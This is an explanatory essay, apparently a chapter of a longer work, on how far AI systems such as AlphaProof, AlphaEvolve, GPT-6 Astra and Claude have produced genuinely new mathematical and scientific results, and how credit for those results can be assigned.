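People can easily mistake a known result for a new one. In October 2025, Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's vice president of science, claimed that GPT-5 had solved 10 previously unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that lists Erdős's problems, pointed out that the model had found existing solutions in published papers. Bloom had considered the problems open only because he hadn't known of those papers.

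Self-improvement may have contributed little even to a new result. The key ideas may have come from human writing in the training data, from reinforcement learning, from a long search while the model worked on the problem, or from a person directing the model.

### AlphaProof

AlphaProof needed a huge supply of statements to prove to get from 100,000 human proofs to a hundred million of its own, but people have written relatively few in Lean, the formal language it uses. According to *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026), DeepMind used automatic translation to produce about 80 million formal problems. A mistranslated problem can still be good practice, because Lean can check a proof of any precise statement, even one that differs from the original problem.

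AlphaProof can also keep training while it works on a hard problem. If every attempt fails, it has no success to learn from, so it practises on many variants of the problem. For example, if the problem asks for every function with a certain property, a variant might assume that the function is linear, or ask only about whole numbers. AlphaProof can prove some of these variants, and training on the proofs makes it better at this small family of problems. It can then prove harder variants, and perhaps the original.

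At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the six problems, including the hardest. AlphaGeometry 2, a separate program for geometry, solved a fourth. Google DeepMind (2024) reported that the two programs together had reached the silver-medal standard. The conditions were easier than the contestants' in some ways. People translated the problems into Lean by hand, and the programs took up to three days on some problems, while contestants have four and a half hours for each set of three.

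The result was not new to mathematics, and the gold medallists scored higher than AlphaProof. Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025) published the full method in *Nature* as *Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning*. They acknowledge that AlphaProof has limitations on other kinds of difficult problems (Nature Asia, 2025).

### Searching with a fixed model, and training on one problem

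AlphaEvolve, which DeepMind announced in May 2025, has produced new results without changing its language model's parameters during the search. A person supplies a starting program and an evaluator, which runs programs and scores them. The language model receives some of the best programs so far and proposes changes. The evaluator scores the changed programs, AlphaEvolve keeps the good ones for later rounds, and the cycle repeats.

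AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4-by-4 matrices (grids of numbers) using 48 multiplications when the entries are complex numbers. The usual method takes 64. In 1969 Volker Strassen showed how to multiply 2-by-2 matrices with 7 multiplications instead of 8. A 4-by-4 matrix is a 2-by-2 matrix whose entries are 2-by-2 blocks, so using his method at both levels takes 7 × 7 = 49. Anyone can check AlphaEvolve's method by multiplying out the formulas.

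Splitting larger matrices into blocks repeatedly increases the saving. The number of multiplications needed for n-by-n matrices then grows as n^2.792 (the exponent is log₄ 48) instead of Strassen's n^2.807. Any claim of novelty needs careful wording, because Abraham Waksman published a method with only 46 multiplications in 1970. His method requires a × b to equal b × a, which is true of numbers but not of matrix blocks, so it can't be applied repeatedly to larger matrices.

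AlphaEvolve's matrix method meets the most demanding standard for exceeding human data, since it is a verified result that people had looked for and not found. The model learned to write programs from human data and earlier training, and an evolutionary search over programs then led to the method. When DeepMind tested the contributions of different parts of the system, the results got worse without the evolutionary loop, and also when a smaller language model proposed all the changes.

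*Learning to Discover at Test Time*, published by Yuksekgonul and colleagues in January 2026, adds training to this kind of search. The researchers used reinforcement learning to train an open OpenAI model, gpt-oss-120b, on one problem at a time. They needed only one excellent solution per problem, so they didn't maximise the average reward r. They maximised

(1/β) · log E[e^(βr)]

where E is the average over the model's answers and a larger β gives the best answers more weight. Suppose one model always scores 0.5, and another scores 1 once in 100 attempts and 0 otherwise. The first has a much higher average, but with β = 10 the second gets a value of 0.54 and the first only 0.5. Training therefore favours the model that is occasionally brilliant.

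One of the problems was Erdős's minimum overlap problem. The goal is to split the whole numbers from 1 to 2n into two sets of equal size, A and B, so that the most common difference a − b, with a from A and b from B, occurs as few times as possible relative to n. For large n, people had lowered the ratio of this count to n to 0.380927, and AlphaEvolve had lowered it to 0.380924. Yuksekgonul and colleagues' model lowered it to 0.380876, an improvement about 16 times as large as AlphaEvolve's. A direct calculation confirms the new figure.

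This too is a verified result that no human had produced, though a small one, and nobody yet knows the lowest possible ratio. On another task, writing fast code for graphics processors, the researchers ran the same search without reinforcement learning on the problem itself and got slower code, so the training contributed something that search alone did not.

### Erdős's open problems

AlphaEvolve and the single-problem method need a score that improves gradually. Most theorems have no such score, because a proof is either complete or it isn't. General-purpose models have nevertheless proved and disproved well-known conjectures since the spring of 2026.

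In May 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model disproved Erdős's unit-distance conjecture, a result that changed many mathematicians' minds. Erdős believed that the maximum number of pairs exactly one unit apart among n points in the plane grows only slightly faster than n. According to Quanta Magazine, the solution used a branch of mathematics that nobody had successfully applied to the problem before, and related techniques solved other important problems within days. The result therefore meets both the standard of surprise and the most demanding standard.

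It still relied heavily on human work. In Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, the mathematician Tim Gowers said that the model "made use of some highly non-trivial mathematics produced by humans", but he thought that no human deserved credit for the solution itself. The written proof is 18 pages long, while a later version in Lean took 1.2 million lines, mostly because Lean's library lacked a deep theorem that the paper could simply cite.

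OpenAI announced another set of results on 1 August in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. The results came with Lean proofs, which establish that the formal statements are true but not how original the arguments are. Experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them. OpenAI had said that no one had made progress on the main result for any of the problems in at least a decade.

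When a company announces only its successes, readers can't tell how often its models fail. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) addressed this with a fixed test for the research organisation Epoch AI. Bloom chose 68 conjectures from the 652 unsolved problems on his website. Each had to be important enough that a human solution would merit a paper in a high-level journal. The models had one attempt, a budget of $300 and 72 hours to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean. They had no internet access but could search 476,000 mathematics papers dated up to 2022.

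Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports the first results. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, solved 2 of the 68 problems, one for $218 and the other for $247. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5 and two versions of Anthropic's Claude Fable solved none. Astra solved three more when Epoch made further attempts with larger budgets and different set-ups.

| Problem | Astra's result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
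|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

The successful attempts cost less than $5,400 in total. All the attempts cost over $220,000, so about 98 per cent of the money went on failures, including 172 attempts at problems that Astra never solved. The whole search cost about $44,000 per solved problem. Some attempts may have failed because writing a proof in Lean can be much harder than finding the argument.

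These five results are strong evidence that a model can go beyond human data. Nobody knew a solution to these problems in August 2026, and the training data of every model Epoch has tested ends before then, so Astra can't have memorised the answers. The proof checker, Comparator, confirms that a submission proves exactly the statement Epoch set. People chose the problems and supplied the library of papers, but nobody guided the model through the proofs.

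By 29 October, people and models had solved 17 of the 68 problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Many of those solutions came from a single release by OpenAI.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that they form 372 families of related results and came from an evaluation with about 4,000 problems. OpenAI published only the results it judged significant enough, so dividing 372 by 4,000 doesn't give the model's success rate.

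OpenAI says in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* that the average result took as much computation as roughly three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, its premium service. Most of the results came from one fixed procedure. The exceptions include two of the most prominent, a proof of part of the Hodge conjecture and a result about the zeros of the Riemann zeta function.

OpenAI supplied Lean proofs for many of the manuscripts but not all, and concedes that some of the others could contain errors. A Lean proof of a correctly stated open problem meets the most demanding standard as soon as it appears. The manuscripts written only in ordinary language remain claims until experts have read them, and experts can't read hundreds quickly. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the independent advisory group of mathematicians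 OpenAI consulted has not endorsed the findings.

OpenAI claimed three more results on 26 October. It released its model's work on two of them, the Kakeya conjecture in geometry and the Exponential Time Hypothesis in computer science. The third is a proof that Yang–Mills theory, a framework used throughout particle physics, is mathematically sound. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that OpenAI has given the 1,147-page proof only to a committee of five physicists. That result meets none of the standards until outsiders can check it.

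### The Navier–Stokes equations

The model behind the October manuscripts had already produced OpenAI's most famous claim. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. For a fluid that can't be compressed, they are

∂u/∂t + (u · ∇)u = ν∇²u − ∇p + f, with ∇ · u = 0

where u is the fluid's velocity at each point, p its pressure, ν its viscosity and f any outside force, such as stirring. For about 90 years, mathematicians had not known whether a smooth flow in three dimensions always stays smooth or whether its speed can become infinite in a finite time, which they call a blow-up. The question is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each.

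On 8 September 2026, OpenAI published *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, with a paper and a Lean proof that a blow-up can happen. About 10,000 agents running the model had worked on the problem. In their solution, a fluid starts at rest and an outside force drives it to a blow-up. The official problem statement allows such a force. The Clay Mathematics Institute said on 11 September that the problem had "apparently been settled", though it is still reviewing the proof. OpenAI doesn't intend to claim the prize.

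After two weeks of checking, a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge found that the Lean proof doesn't match the argument in the paper. OpenAI has confirmed the discrepancy, according to Deutschlandfunk Nova's *Formel und Code stimmen nicht überein*, and says its models may have found two different proofs. Hansen believes the Lean code does contain a solution. If he is right, the result stands, but the paper doesn't explain why the Lean proof works.

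The origin of the ideas is also in dispute. Hours before OpenAI's announcement, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released AI-assisted results on related equations. They built on several years of work on forced blow-ups by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. Buckmaster asked whether OpenAI had drawn on drafts that he and Alpöge had kept in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. According to Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations*, OpenAI replied that neither its researchers nor its agents had seen the work before its release, and that Buckmaster's Codex prompts couldn't have influenced the system, even through training. Outsiders can't check this without access to the company's records.

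On 20 November, Buckmaster and Alpöge claimed a blow-up with no outside force, which would be a stronger result. A key step depends on a file of numerical data that they haven't yet released, so nobody else can fully check the claim.

### The Riemann hypothesis

The same day, Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had developed with Anthropic's model Claude. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, states that every zero of the zeta function has a real part of exactly one half, apart from a known set at −2, −4, −6 and so on. The zeros determine how far the number of primes differs from a standard estimate. Generations of mathematicians had tried to prove the hypothesis.

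The proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean. Within a day, other specialists had checked it in four ways, which the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes:

- Experts had already vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis, which is part of Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics.
- Dozens of people compiled the code without errors and got the same exported proof.
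- Two independent tools confirmed that the code proves exactly that statement.
- Several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted the exported proof. Two of them come with a formal proof that they can't accept a false one.

This is much stronger verification than most published theorems receive, although no person has read the whole argument. Datta (2026) reports in *Claude AI-led proof may have finally unlocked 167-year-old math riddle* that one team has since cut the code to about 76,000 lines, less than half a per cent of the original. The hypothesis implies one of OpenAI's October claims, that the zeta function has no zeros with a real part above 7/8, so that claim is true even if OpenAI's argument for it contains a mistake.

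This result meets the most demanding standard as clearly as any described here, but a person and a model produced it together. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* reports that Alpöge chose the approach and steered the work towards a simpler version of the problem that he already understood. Claude then supplied key steps, and Alpöge admits that he isn't yet expert in those parts. According to Quanta Magazine, the proof seems to have required the expertise of the person guiding the model, unlike other recent AI results.

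An earlier result allows a rough comparison. When asked to resolve the Riemann hypothesis, Claude failed but produced a different result about the zeta function as a by-product, and Anthropic's own mathematicians examined it. Alpöge's guidance may explain why the later attempt succeeded, but a better model or more computation may also explain it.

### Work that no program can check

Some of the strongest claims outside mathematics concern persuasion. Researchers can measure what listeners do after hearing an argument, although no program can decide whether the argument is persuasive. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, a June 2026 preprint, Hackenburg and colleagues report that AI systems out-persuaded debate champions and were nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money.

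These systems are clearly more persuasive than a typical person. They probably also beat every demonstrator, since few people whose writing is in the training data can be much more persuasive than a debate champion. But a system could win more donations without making a new argument, by choosing well among familiar ones and adapting them to the listener, much as the chess imitators beat their demonstrators by avoiding blunders.

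Research is harder to judge, because a paper's value depends on whether the question was worth asking and whether the evidence answers it. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the questions went similarly.

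The authors judged that the agents fell short of the people they were competing with, so neither paper exceeded human data in any of the four senses. Two papers are a small sample, and authors may prefer their own approach to a question. Still, these models could do the programming, where tests show whether the code works, but failed at the part that only people could assess.

Anthropic announced on 23 September 2026 that Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system, Reuters reported. A group in Copenhagen told the *New York Times* that it had studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude. Laboratory experiments can test whether an enzyme system is real, but they can't settle who discovered it. If the group's account is right, some of the crucial information came from people during the work. The discovery may still be new to science, but it would be weak evidence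 that Claude had gone beyond what humans gave it.

### Why credit is hard to assign

An ablation could separate the causes of a result like the Navier–Stokes proof. A laboratory would give the same open problems to the base model and the finished model, each with and without a long search and with and without hints from a mathematician. If the finished model solved 100 problems with a long search and the base model solved 90 under the same conditions, reinforcement learning would have added little beyond efficiency. If the base model solved only 5, most of the results would depend on training after pretraining.

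The leading laboratories haven't published such comparisons for their closed models. Epoch AI complains that the most impressive results have come from inside AI companies, which disclose little about the experiments behind them. OpenAI disclosed more than usual in its October release, including ten summaries of the model's reasoning and the number of problems attempted, but it left out the prompts and the model's name. Outsiders can't run the comparison themselves because the base models are rarely public.

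No mathematician guided the models on the Erdős set, which removes one of the unknowns. Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol also had the same budget and tools, so Astra's lead must come from the models themselves or from luck, and luck is unlikely to explain the two problems that Astra solved at every attempt. But a new model usually differs from its predecessor in its pretraining data, size and reinforcement learning, and Epoch's scores can't separate the effects of these changes.

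The best evidence about what causes such results therefore comes from AlphaEvolve and the single-problem training runs, although their discoveries were much smaller than the Navier–Stokes and Riemann proofs. In both cases, the researchers removed parts of the system and measured how much worse it performed. These experiments show that search against a reliable score can take a model past known human results, and that training on a problem during the search can take it further. They don't show how much the same methods contributed to the two proofs.
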